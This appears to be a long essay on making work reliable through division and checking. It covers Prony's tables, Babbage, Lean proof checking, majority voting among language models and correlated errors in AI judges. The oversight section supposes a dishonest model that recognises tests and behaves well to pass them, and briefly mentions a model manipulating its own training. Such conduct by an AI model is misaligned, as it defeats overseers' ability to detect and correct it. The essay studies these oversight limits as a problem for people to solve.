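Prony put the workforce at sixty or eighty people in all in 1801, but at 150 to 200 by 1832. Roegel thinks there were probably never more than 20 or 25 computers at a time. The astronomer Jérôme Lalande counted fifteen in 1795, producing 600 results a day between them. Roegel also estimates that if each computer finished 100 correct values a day, calculating 400,000 values twice would take 8,000 days of work, which sixteen people could do in 500 days.

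Not all the computers were beginners, either. Of the fifteen people who signed sheets, four were on the payroll in late 1795 as geographers. Writers often say the computers were hairdressers who lost their work when the Revolution abolished aristocratic hairstyles. The story seems to come from an 1824 lecture by Prony's friend Charles Dupin. Roegel sees no reason to reject it altogether, but suspects that there were only two or three hairdressers and that later writers made too much of them.

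The main tables were finished around the middle of 1796, according to Roegel, and filled seventeen large volumes in each of two copies. Peaucelle says the first calculation was finished by March 1795 and the checking continued until early 1798. Either way, this was fast, but nobody ever printed the tables in full. The printer, Firmin Didot, had set about 500 pages when the collapse of France's paper money made his contract worthless. The British government offered to share the cost in 1819 but withdrew in 1824, probably because the price had risen and British users did not want the right angle divided into 100 parts. Peaucelle calls the project a failure and accuses Prony of hiding it by blaming the government and keeping quiet about the quality of the figures.

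### How good were the figures?

For logarithms above 10,000, the tables nearly always meet their target of 12 correct decimals. The two manuscripts are also almost identical there, which Roegel takes as a sign that somebody compared them carefully and had the faulty sheets redone. But he warns that the copies also share many errors, so their agreement does not show that the numbers are right. For example, the starting third difference for 10,400 is too small by 11 units in both. Over 200 steps, that error shifts the logarithm by about 14 units in the fourteenth decimal, however carefully the computers add.

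The engineer Pierre Lefort, who in the 1850s became the first person to study the tables closely, found that Prony and his assistants had an almost unshakeable faith in their results. Two of the computers, Jean Baptiste Letellier and Jean Désiré Guyétant, had compared the tables with those that the English mathematician Henry Briggs published in 1624, and had listed 31 errors in Briggs that were not in his own list of corrections. This was a real achievement that needed hardly any mathematics, but four of their corrections were wholly or partly wrong. For the logarithm of 1,082, both French copies had the same wrong digit, so the two men blamed Briggs, although another volume of their own tables had the right value.

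Lefort also noticed strips of paper pasted over the last lines of some stretches, with new figures written on them. He thought these were arbitrary adjustments to make each stretch match the start of the next. Roegel worked out that the new figures had been properly calculated, working backwards from the next starting value. This shortens the distance over which errors can grow, and he believes the purpose was to improve accuracy, although he could not find a consistent rule for when the computers did it.

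The harshest critic was the Scottish mathematician Edward Sang, who computed even larger tables with his daughters. He objected in 1875 that the stretches were too long, and that a computer found out only at the end whether the work was right. He suspected that computers had therefore swapped sheets and corrected their figures to match, and complained of a "laxity of discipline". Sang had never seen the tables, and Roegel thinks he exaggerated. Computers who valued their jobs would have risked them by cheating, and the calculators would probably have noticed. But Roegel knows of one entry, in a small auxiliary table, where at least one person evidently concealed an error.

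Sang had a stronger case when he said that the tables were not precise enough for checking other tables. The logarithm of 26,188 begins 4.41810 23322 4996, and Prony's tables have 4.41810 23322 5014. Both round to the same twelve decimals, but when rounded to ten, the true value ends in 2 and Prony's ends in 3. Lefort had relied on Prony's figure to "correct" an older table that was already right. Sang gave seven examples of this kind.

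Roegel concludes that the method suited people who could only add and subtract, but that the work should have been better organised. More care, especially over some of the starting values, would have made the results more accurate.

### Why Babbage wanted a machine

The beginners did a vast amount of adding rather than mathematicians' work. They produced most of a work that they were too weak to produce alone, because mathematicians had first worked out how to make addition sufficient. Few of these computers could have found a starting value or explained why the fourth difference needed 22 decimals. Prony and Legendre could have done all the work themselves, given the time. They knew in advance how errors would grow, and their calculators could check a finished sheet against a number obtained independently.

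Babbage concluded that if the computers needed no understanding of what they were doing, a machine could replace them. To persuade doubtful readers, he asked them to imagine three clocks that do the same work as the computers. Each clock has one hand, a string, and a bell that strikes the number the hand points to when someone pulls the string. Clock A points to 1, B to 3 and C to 2. Each stroke of B moves A's hand forward by one, and each stroke of C moves B's forward by one. When someone pulls the strings in order, A strikes 1, B strikes 3 and moves A to 4, and C strikes 2 and moves B to 5. On the following rounds, A strikes 4, 9, 16 and 25.

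By 1822 Babbage had built a small *difference engine* on this principle, which produced up to 44 digits a minute. A full-sized one would also have removed the confusion over rounding. According to Roegel, Babbage's design kept all the orders of differences to the same number of decimals, so the machine would never have to round one before adding it to another. It could also subtract by adding. On a ten-digit machine, adding 9,999,999,983 and dropping the extra leading digit has the same effect as taking away 17. Babbage never completed a full-sized engine, but the design shows how little judgement the human computers' part of the work required.

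In his letter to Davy, Babbage estimated that the engine would cut Prony's workforce from 96 people to twelve. The starting values could be three or four times as far apart, since carrying the extra digits would hardly slow a machine, and the calculators would therefore have less work too. One or two mathematicians would be enough, because the formulas already existed. But Babbage did not propose a machine to choose the formulas or calculate the starting values. Apart from a few people to mind the engine, everyone he would have kept understood the mathematics.

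## When does checking every part make the whole reliable?

Prony's calculators could check the end of a run of logarithms and still miss a miscopied digit in the middle. In a *formal proof*, by contrast, correct parts guarantee a correct whole. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, nearly always with a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic.

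A formal proof is a list of statements, each of which is either an axiom (a starting assumption) or follows from earlier statements by one of a fixed set of rules. If the axioms are true and no rule leads from true statements to a false one, then each statement in turn is true, down to the last, which is the theorem. This argument holds for a proof of any length.

Joining the parts of a formal proof takes no judgement either. Each step can use only the earlier statements that it names, so a checker that looks at those has looked at everything relevant. In a program, one piece can affect another in a way that no question sheet mentions, which is why pieces 112 and 305 at the clinic were dangerous together.

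### A proof that no checker could have found

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof with Claude, the company's AI model. It is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The clinic's security engineer would need about 38 years of full-time work to read it at 250 lines an hour.

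The people who maintain Lean and its library of existing mathematics, Mathlib, took a day to certify that both the statement and the proof are correct (Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Several checking programs, written by different people in different programming languages, had accepted the proof. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a separate check of all 175,187 files, which found that the results depend on no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones.

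None of these programs could have found the proof. They apply rules to one step at a time, very fast, and cannot distinguish a promising idea from a hopeless one. They are about as weak as an overseer can be, yet they settled whether an argument was valid on a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for 167 years. This is the best evidence so far for the claim about reach, that checking in parts can work when the overseer could not have done the task.

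It worked because Alpöge and Claude did the difficult work of writing out the argument in steps small enough for a simple program to follow. The checkers did not have to trust this division, because the check would have failed at any gap in the argument.

The guarantee assumes that the checking program works. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), explained in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the disproof exploited a bug in Lean's checker. A slightly out-of-date version of an independent checker also accepted it, because of an unrelated bug. The maintainers wrote a fix within an hour of the bug report.

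De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Lean now comes with four additional checkers. One has a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, provided that standard set theory is consistent. Claude wrote that checker and its proof under heavy human supervision, so relying on it alone to check Claude's other work would be slightly awkward. But the official checker and several third-party checkers also accepted the Riemann proof.

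### What the check leaves open

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the statement someone typed, but not that the statement is what they meant. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who runs the Xena blog, gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. Someone writing this in Lean can easily forget that Lean's natural numbers include 0. The statement they type is then false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but Lean still accepts it as well-formed.

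That slip would soon come to light, since nobody could prove the false version. A slip that makes the statement easier than intended is more dangerous, because the proof will go through. People can also simply assume that the Lean code covers more than it does. OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. In around 38 cases, Buzzard found, the code did not even state the paper's main theorem, let alone prove it. (OpenAI had never claimed that it did.)

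The Riemann proof is reliable in this respect because the people who proved the hypothesis did not choose its formal statement. Mathlib already contained one, which experts had vetted and Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. The Lean and Mathlib communities used two separate programs to confirm that Alpöge's theorem was exactly this statement.

Other statements are much harder to vet. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a huge theorem about symmetry. The theorem's formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library that AI wrote. Buzzard had yet to meet anyone who claimed to have checked all of them carefully, and he thought the best evidence for the statement was that Axiom's system had proved it.

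The clinic would have the same difficulty if it asked for a formal proof that its backup program is safe. Somebody would have to define "safe", and leaving crash reports out of the definition would do as much harm as leaving them out of a question sheet.

The check also doesn't help anyone understand the proof. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Alpöge released only the Lean code because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide with the help of several AI models. It derives the hypothesis from one main inequality, which it does not yet prove. It reduces the inequality to thirteen further assumptions that the reader has to take from the Lean code.

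How much this matters depends on what the overseer wants. An overseer who only needs to know whether the hypothesis is true can rely on the check, but one who wants to use the ideas elsewhere must wait for people to extract them, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects to take years. Readable proofs have their own problems. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page proof of the same result by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI. Another mathematician had been reading it for months. Torres reports that within about eight hours, people using AI models had written to Vakil about problems in the proof.

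### When the workers make mistakes

Most jobs have no program that can check each step with certainty. Suppose people or models do the steps, and each gets any given step right 99% of the time. If a job has 1,000 steps and one mistake ruins it, the chance of success is 0.99^1000, or about one in 23,000.

If three workers do each step and the majority's answer is used, a step goes wrong only when at least two of them get it wrong. This happens with probability 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.0003, so the chance of getting through all 1,000 steps rises to about 0.74. With five workers on each step, the chance is about 0.99, compared with nearly zero for one worker, and the job takes five times the labour.

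The workers have to vote after every step. If three people each did all 1,000 steps and compared only their final answers, each would still have a 0.00004 chance of being right, so there would almost never be a correct majority. This is a sound reason to divide work into small pieces, independent of any gains in dexterity or savings on wages.

The Marquis de Condorcet worked out the underlying result in 1785 while studying juries and assemblies. If voters on a yes-or-no question are each right more than half the time, and make their mistakes independently, then a majority is more reliable than one voter and becomes almost infallible as the group grows. If each is right less than half the time, a majority is less reliable than one voter and gets worse as the group grows. Three voters who are each right 40% of the time reach a correct majority 35% of the time. With eleven such voters the figure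 is 25%, and with 101 it is about 2%.

John von Neumann added a complication in the 1950s, when he asked how to build a reliable computer from unreliable parts. In his problem, the part that counts the votes can fail too. If each of three inputs is wrong with probability η, and the counter gives the wrong result with probability ε, the output is wrong with probability

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

Von Neumann showed that repeated voting can keep errors under control as long as ε is below one sixth. But the formula shows that the output can never be more reliable than whoever counts the votes. In the 1,000-step job with three workers on each step, the chance of success drops from 0.74 to 0.27 if that counter makes one mistake in every thousand comparisons.

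A computer can count votes with hardly any mistakes when the answers are numbers or moves in a game. Deciding whether two paragraphs about the safety of a plan agree is much harder, and itself takes judgement.

All these figures also assume that workers make their mistakes independently, which copies of one model may well not do. (*Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) replaces this assumption with a model in which nine voters sometimes enter a shared state of failure.)

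### Why more possible answers can help

Condorcet's threshold of one half applies to questions with two possible answers, where everyone who is wrong votes for the same answer. When a question has many possible answers, voters who are wrong may choose different ones.

Suppose each worker is right 40% of the time, and the other 60% is spread evenly over six wrong answers. If a hundred workers vote, about forty will choose the right answer and about ten will choose each wrong one. Even with only three workers, at least two will agree about 52% of the time, and the answer they agree on will be right 68% of the time. On a yes-or-no question, three workers who are each right 40% of the time will always produce a majority, but it will usually be wrong.

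The right answer wins if it gets more votes than the most popular wrong answer, even if the wrong answers together get more. This helps with a question like "which line sends data over the network?", where a careless reader could pick any of a hundred lines, but not if most careless readers pick the same line, perhaps because a comment beside it mentions the internet. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Scaling of LLMs*, similarly note that voting methods for language models rely on frequent answers tending to be correct, which may fail when a faulty line of reasoning dominates.

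### The O-ring objection

The economist Michael Kremer was much more pessimistic about what large numbers of workers can achieve in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993). He named his model after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. In the model, a product requires several tasks, and each worker has a quality *q* between 0 and 1, the average share of the product's value that survives their task. The value of the finished product is proportional to all the *q*s multiplied together. Ten workers with a *q* of 0.99 keep about 90% of the value, while ten with a *q* of 0.9 keep about 35%. If even one worker has a *q* of 0, the product is worthless.

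In this model, good workers are worth most alongside other good workers. Replacing a 0.9 worker with a 0.99 worker saves 8.2% of the product's full value if the nine others are at 0.99, but only 3.5% if they are at 0.9. Firms with skilled staff will therefore outbid the rest for more skilled workers, who will end up working together. Babbage's pin-makers could mix highly paid and badly paid workers because one crooked head did not spoil the other pins.

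Kremer's model and the voting model use the same multiplication, but Kremer assumes that an employer cannot replace one good worker with several mediocre ones, while voting relies on that replacement. It is possible only if several people can do the same task and compare their results before anybody relies on them. For example, three surgeons can each read the same scan and go with the majority, but they cannot do the same with removing an appendix, because it can be removed only once.

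When workers can repeat a task, adding more of them can make up for lower individual quality. A majority vote of three independent workers who are each right 99% of the time is as reliable as one worker who is right 99.97% of the time. But on a yes-or-no question, adding workers helps only if each is right more than half the time. No number of voters who are right 40% of the time will match one person who is right 60% of the time, so Kremer's conclusion that quantity can't replace quality holds for them even if they can repeat the task as often as they like.

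### A million moves without a mistake

One test of step-by-step voting used the Towers of Hanoi, a children's puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks ordered by size, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of *D* disks takes at least 2*ᴰ* − 1 moves, so ten disks take 1,023 and twenty take 1,048,575.

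Language models in 2025, working alone, could usually solve the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with five or six disks but failed completely with a few more. They seem to have failed mostly because small errors accumulated. In *A model of errors in transformers* (2026), models received an explicit rule for choosing every move with ten disks, and their accuracy still fell as the number of moves grew, as expected if each move carried a small chance of random error.

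Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tried to solve the puzzle with twenty disks. They gave each move to a separate call to gpt-4.1-mini, a small and cheap model from OpenAI. Each call received the rules, the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model had to reply with the next move and the resulting position, and the system passed both to the next call.

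For each move, the system kept collecting answers until one of them was three votes ahead of every other. Suppose that a single answer is right with probability *p*, and that all the wrong votes go to the same rival. The right answer then gets *k* votes ahead first with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)*ᵏ*).

In preliminary tests, gpt-4.1-mini got about 0.22% of moves wrong. At that rate, a single run would contain about 2,300 mistakes. According to the formula, requiring a lead of two votes gives less than a 1% chance of a perfect run, while requiring a lead of three gives about 99%. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of moves, so a much longer task would need only slightly more voting.

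Meyerson and colleagues also projected what other models would need for a 95% chance of a perfect run:

| Model | Moves wrong in tests | Lead needed | Projected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 3.6% | 6 | $1,700 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 0.2% | 3 | $3,500 |
| o3-mini | 0.2% | 3 | $9,400 |
| gpt-4.1-nano | 35.7% | 29 | $41,900 |
| haiku-4.5 | 18.4% | 12 | $71,200 |
| llama-3.2-3B | 100% | none is enough | – |

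These projections show what it costs to replace quality with numbers. A model that gets more than a third of its moves wrong could in theory do the job, but it would cost twelve times as much as gpt-4.1-mini, despite a lower price per word. The model that got every move wrong could not do it at any price. (The team passed over the cheapest option because the service that ran it was less dependable.)

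Before counting votes, the system also discarded answers that looked suspicious because they ran past 750 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) or broke the required format. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly one time in ten, and shorter ones about one time in a thousand. Discarding suspicious answers barely changed the overall error rate, but it reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong, which matters more when votes decide the answer.

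The full run made all 1,048,575 moves without an error. Nearly all of them needed only a few votes, but move 10,241 needed eighteen. Several answers proposed the same illegal move, treating the bottom disk on one peg as the top one. They did not all record the resulting position the same way, so the system counted them as votes for different answers.

The researchers supplied both the strategy and the division of the work. Every prompt contained the standard method, which alternates between moving the smallest disk one peg clockwise and making the only legal move with another disk. The team chose a single move as the unit of work and said it was testing execution, not insight. *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), from Cognizant, the technology company where most of the researchers work, describes the achievement as flawless execution of "a known plan".

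Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a few lines of ordinary code can also solve the puzzle. When they gave models no strategy, the models most often suggested the same one that the prompts had supplied. So gpt-4.1-mini was in much the same position as Prony's computers, who could do each addition but could not keep it up for a whole set of tables. The experiment shows that division and voting can make up for a lack of stamina on a very large scale, but it did not test whether they can make up for a lack of understanding.

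In a small follow-up, the team let models propose the splits and vote on those too. This system multiplied pairs of five-digit numbers without error and pairs of six-digit numbers with about 95% accuracy. This result is more interesting in principle, though long multiplication also has a well-known method.

### Moves that a model keeps getting wrong

Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of the million-move run. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) uses the run to illustrate a mathematical theory of checking but includes no new trials. In the most useful follow-up, a similar system often failed on a different puzzle.

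In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) used Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two blocks of *n* pieces on a single row must swap places by sliding and jumping. The solution takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves, so thirteen pieces a side need only 195, far fewer than a million. They again put the strategy in the prompt and gave each move to a separate call, with voting until one answer was three votes ahead. OpenAI's o4-mini solved the puzzle in 76% of runs with eleven pieces a side and in 16% with twelve, and failed with thirteen.

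In the Towers of Hanoi, o4-mini was fairly reliable on every move. In Checkers Jumping, it was almost perfect on most moves but wrong more than half the time on a few. Suppose a model makes 194 of 195 moves almost flawlessly but is right only 40% of the time on the remaining one, with all its wrong votes going to the same answer. Its average accuracy is about 99.7%, but if voting continues until one answer leads by three votes, it will get the hard move right only 23% of the time. Requiring a larger lead will make this worse. Voting improves reliability only if the right answer is more likely than any wrong one at every step, and a high average accuracy doesn't guarantee that.

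The results can therefore look odd. With voting, GPT-5.2, a newer OpenAI model, solved the puzzle in 96% of runs with sixteen pieces a side but in none with fifteen, although fifteen takes fewer moves. Most of the hard moves were hard for only one model, so a different model might have managed them.

Pushkin and Abbé got better results by making some of the subtasks larger. When the first votes on a move disagreed, their system asked the model to plan eight moves ahead, both from the current position and from the one before it, and then took a vote among those plans. Planning ahead can reveal that a move is bad, and with this change o4-mini solved the thirteen-piece version in 76% of runs. But if the first votes all agree on a wrong move, the system accepts it without planning ahead.

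## What happens when workers and checkers make the same mistakes?

A *shared error* is a mistake that several workers or checkers all make, so comparing their answers does not reveal it. An example is a wrong move that gets all the first votes, as could happen in Checkers Jumping. A long job can tolerate very few shared errors.

In the job of 1,000 steps, where each worker gets 1% of steps wrong, three voters had a 74% chance of success if their mistakes were independent. Now suppose that half the mistakes are shared, so that everyone gives the same wrong answer on 0.5% of steps. Voting can correct the other mistakes but not these. The chance that a job contains no shared mistakes is 0.995^1000, or about 0.7%, so the chance of success can't exceed that, however many voters are added. Three voters already reach about 0.6%.

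An unlimited crowd of voters has at least an even chance of finishing a job without error only if no more than about 7% of the mistakes are shared. For a 99% chance, the limit is about 0.1%. An overseer can't tell from the votes alone whether a job is within these limits, because a unanimous vote looks the same whether the answer is right or wrong.

### Human computers who agreed on the wrong answer

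In 1834 the science lecturer Dionysius Lardner wrote in *The calculating engine*, a long article about Babbage's machine, that people working separately often make exactly the same error. He reported that Prony had many times seen three or more human computers return the same wrong number. (Some editions credit the article to Babbage, who supplied most of the technical material.)

His best example is the star χ Cephei. Two people separately calculated its position for the Astronomical Society's catalogue and got the same wrong figures. A Mr Stratford then examined the catalogue carefully and missed the mistake. The astronomer Francis Baily suspected an error and recalculated the position, but at first he got the same wrong answer. He found the mistake by accident when he went over the calculation again. The first three calculations all agreed, so a majority vote would have chosen the wrong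 position.

Lardner gave no figures for how often this happened, and he had a motive to make errors sound common. The historian Doron Swade writes in *Automatic Computation* that Lardner's article grew out of a lecture tour on which he played up the scandal of faulty tables because his hosts thought the mathematics too hard for their audiences. The χ Cephei case is better evidence than his general remarks because he took it from the Astronomical Society's memoirs.

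The *Nautical Almanac*, the British government's annual tables for navigators, had relied on comparison since the 1760s. *Manufacturing the Nautical Almanac* (Baker, Dunn and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Astronomer Royal, Nevil Maskelyne, employed computers supervised by "comparers". A comparer can catch one computer's slip by comparing two people's results, but only if neither copied from the other, because copied results always agree. The comparer also needs to be someone who won't repeat the computers' mistakes. After the comparer Malachy Hitchins died in 1809, Mary Edwards, one of the almanac's computers, took over some of the comparing. Colonial Williamsburg's *The story of Mary Edwards* reports that for a while she compared six months of tables for each almanac while still computing six months. She knew the work thoroughly, but presumably had much the same habits as the people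 she was checking.

### Why a different method is a better check

Lardner thought separate calculations were a more decisive check if people used different methods, and his own evidence suggests why. A comparison of Michael Taylor's logarithms with an independent French manuscript revealed nineteen errors in Taylor's, eighteen of them from carrying a digit wrongly. Some steps in a sum are easier to get wrong than others, and a second person who repeats the sum faces the same difficult carries. Someone who uses another formula has different carries to make, so any mistake is likely to be in a different place. If each method gives a wrong result once in a hundred times and the mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong only once in 10,000 times, and even then the two wrong numbers will probably differ.

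Prony's calculators made a check of this kind when they compared the last result in a run of additions with a value from a formula. Comparing the two manuscripts was a weaker check, because both could start from the same faulty difference.

Two methods can still fail together if they rely on the same information. Babbage warned Davy that "independent computers using the same tables will agree in the same errors". Lardner reported that people preparing tables for the survey of Ireland found six mistakes common to several apparently independent sets of logarithms. A wider search found the same six in thirteen sets printed in London between 1633 and 1822, in six from the Continent, and in one printed in Chinese characters. Lardner concluded that the compilers had copied from one another, starting with tables that Adriaan Vlacq published in 1628. One of the mistakes, found in all twenty sets,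 apparently arose when two pieces of type came loose during printing and the printers put them back in each other's places.

At the clinic, a second reader with the same question sheet repeats the first reader's method. A different method would be to run the backup program on invented patient records and watch what it sends over the network. That could expose the leak between pieces 112 and 305 even if the planner had never thought of temporary stores, as long as somebody made the program crash.

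### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Software engineers turned the idea of separate calculation into *N-version programming*. Several teams write a program from the same specification, all the versions run at once, and the system uses the output that most of them agree on. The method looks extremely reliable if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested whether versions fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

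Knight and Leveson had students write 27 programs, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, without discussing them with one another. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a possible missile. Knight and Leveson gave every student fifteen examples for debugging, and accepted a program only after it had passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of another program that had already been tested on several million.

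Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million cases. Given the individual failure rates, independent failures would have produced about 126 such cases. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

Programs from different universities also failed on the same cases. One Virginia program failed 323 times, and one Irvine program failed on every one of those cases. If their failures had been independent, the two programs would probably not have failed together even once.

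About half of the faults Knight and Leveson found occurred in more than one program. Some came from gaps in the students' knowledge of geometry. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0° or 180°, and more than one student forgot about 180°. In a subtler case, four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory but can give the wrong answer on a computer that rounds. Faults made by only one person may also be easier to catch in testing, so a larger share of the faults that remain would be shared ones.

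The experiment used one small problem, and the programs were at most about 1,000 lines long. Supporters of N-version programming criticised it, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of misdescribing it. Knight and Leveson had originally concluded only that voting among versions may well help, but that engineers who assume the versions fail independently will overestimate how much.

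Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming that programs fail independently at the reliability that life-critical systems need. If two programs each fail once in a million hours, independence implies that they fail together about once in a trillion hours, and nobody can run a test for that long.

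The main practical obstacle used to be the cost of writing a program several times. Language models have removed much of that cost, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with many versions again. The value of the extra versions depends on how often the models make the same mistakes.

### How often do language models err together?

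Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) report in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that language models often make the same mistakes. When two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% if they had picked their wrong answers at random. That result covers 349 models and 12,032 multiple-choice questions. For 71 models on another set of 14,042 questions, the average was 60%, compared with 33% at random. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

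Models from the same company were more alike, but so were more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed. This may be because better models no longer make silly mistakes, only tempting ones. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers as equally attractive. For an overseer, a shared error does the same damage whatever its cause, but if the questions cause it, buying a model from another company won't help much.

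Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar result with a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two good models will agree on most questions simply because both are right. Suppose each is right on 80% of four-option questions. If their answers were otherwise unrelated, they would agree 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 × ⅓, or about 65%, of the time. If they really agree 80% of the time, the measure is

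(0.80 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65),

or about 0.42. A score of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. (The full version also uses the probability that each model gives to every option.) Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy, and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Similarity rose with accuracy on both of their tests. The difficulty of the questions explained little of the trend.

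Similarity also distorts checking. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark another's answers, it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one. It therefore overrated weaker models, especially related ones, and underrated stronger ones. Goel and colleagues found that all nine of their judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after controlling for accuracy. A judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, scored against an answer key, the Qwen model got 41% and the Llama model 51%.

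These studies mostly used models from 2024 or earlier. Research from 2026 has found much the same with newer ones, and gives a better idea of what it does to a vote. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) sets out a standard formula. If *N* voters' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the group is worth

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

independent voters. As *N* grows, this approaches 1/ρ, so at a correlation of 0.5 even an unlimited crowd is worth only two. The table applies the formula to correlations from two other studies. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had small models make rough numerical estimates. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) had models judge which of two answers was better.

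| Group | Correlation of errors | Number in group | Worth in independent voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates from one small model | 0.91 | 30 | 1.1 |
| Estimates from different small models | 0.59 | 30 | 1.7 |
| Judges that are all leading models | 0.44 | 6 | 1.9 |
| One leading model and one open-weight model as judges | 0.07 | 2 | 1.9 |

On these figures, a pair of dissimilar judges provides as much independent evidence as six leading models. But the formula measures variety, not accuracy, and the open-weight judges (models that anybody can download) were less accurate on this test. Choosing leading models from different companies made almost no difference: their errors had a correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 among models all from Google's Gemini family.

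Voting can still be useful when answers are highly correlated. Repeated answers from one model are correlated largely because some questions are harder for it than others. These differences in difficulty did no harm in the million-move run, because the small model's most common answer was right at every move.

Even when measured accurately, correlations between pairs of models can understate how often all the models fail at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that fifteen leading models were all wrong on 16 of 480 questions in one set and 6 of 200 in a harder one. That is about 3%, far more than a standard statistical model predicted from the pairwise correlations. The gap remained with only one model from each company, although its exact size is uncertain because there were so few such questions.

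In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), when models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model alone was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but the vote gave no way to tell which. Weaker models, rather than shared mistakes, may explain part of the vote's lower score, but an overseer without an answer key wouldn't know which models those were.

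### Two judgements and one assumption

These tests have an answer key, and the workers give definite answers. Overseeing AI may require combining uncertain judgements, which Bowkis and colleagues argue existing oversight procedures can't do properly. Debate, for instance, breaks a claim into a deductive argument, which is sound if every step is sound. But an overall safety assessment has to combine probabilities, and those probabilities may depend on the same assumptions.

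Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 50% chance that a model is dishonest, and asks two workers to test it. One looks at its answers to trick questions, and the other at its behaviour in a staged office. Both tests work only if the model can't tell it is being tested, which is 80% likely. In that case, each test has a 90% chance of catching a dishonest model. If the model can tell, a dishonest one behaves well and passes both. Honest models always pass.

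A dishonest model passes one test with probability 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2, or 0.28. After one pass, the chance that the model is dishonest falls from 50% to 0.28/1.28, or about 22%, and each worker can correctly report this figure. A dishonest model passes both tests with probability 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2, or 0.208, so after two passes the chance that the model is dishonest is about 17%. An overseer who treats the two reports as independent would instead calculate 0.28²/(1 + 0.28²), or about 7%.

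More tests of the same kind make the overseer more confident without making the model much safer to trust. After ten passes, the chance of dishonesty is about three in a million by the careless calculation, but still about 17% by the correct one. If the assumption is false, the tests provide no evidence and the chance is still 50%.

The error here came from combining the two workers' reports. Neither worker made a mistake, so checking each report again would not reveal the error. Bowkis and colleagues give a similar example, in which ten research papers all suggest that a new AI system is safe but rely on the same theory of how such systems behave.

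The overseer in the example knows what the two tests have in common, but Bowkis and colleagues expect many real connections to be unknown. AI researchers may share training data, and human reviewers may share biases. Three or more pieces of evidence can depend on each other even when no two of them do. The connections can also change suddenly. For example, if a new model learns to manipulate its own training, the conclusions of every paper that had ruled this out stop being true at once.

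Their argument is conceptual, and they report no experiment in which an oversight procedure failed this way. It applies to the kind of safety assessment that AI developers most want help with, though not to a task like checking a formal proof.

### What might reduce shared errors?

Knight and Leveson thought software engineers should stop relying on chance to make their programs different. Hardware engineers study how supposedly separate parts could fail together, and change the design to prevent it. For AI, the nearest equivalent with measured results is choosing judges that differ from one another. The correlation of 0.07 between leading and open-weight judges is encouraging, but it comes from one test, and an overseer would still have to decide how much weight to give the less accurate judge.

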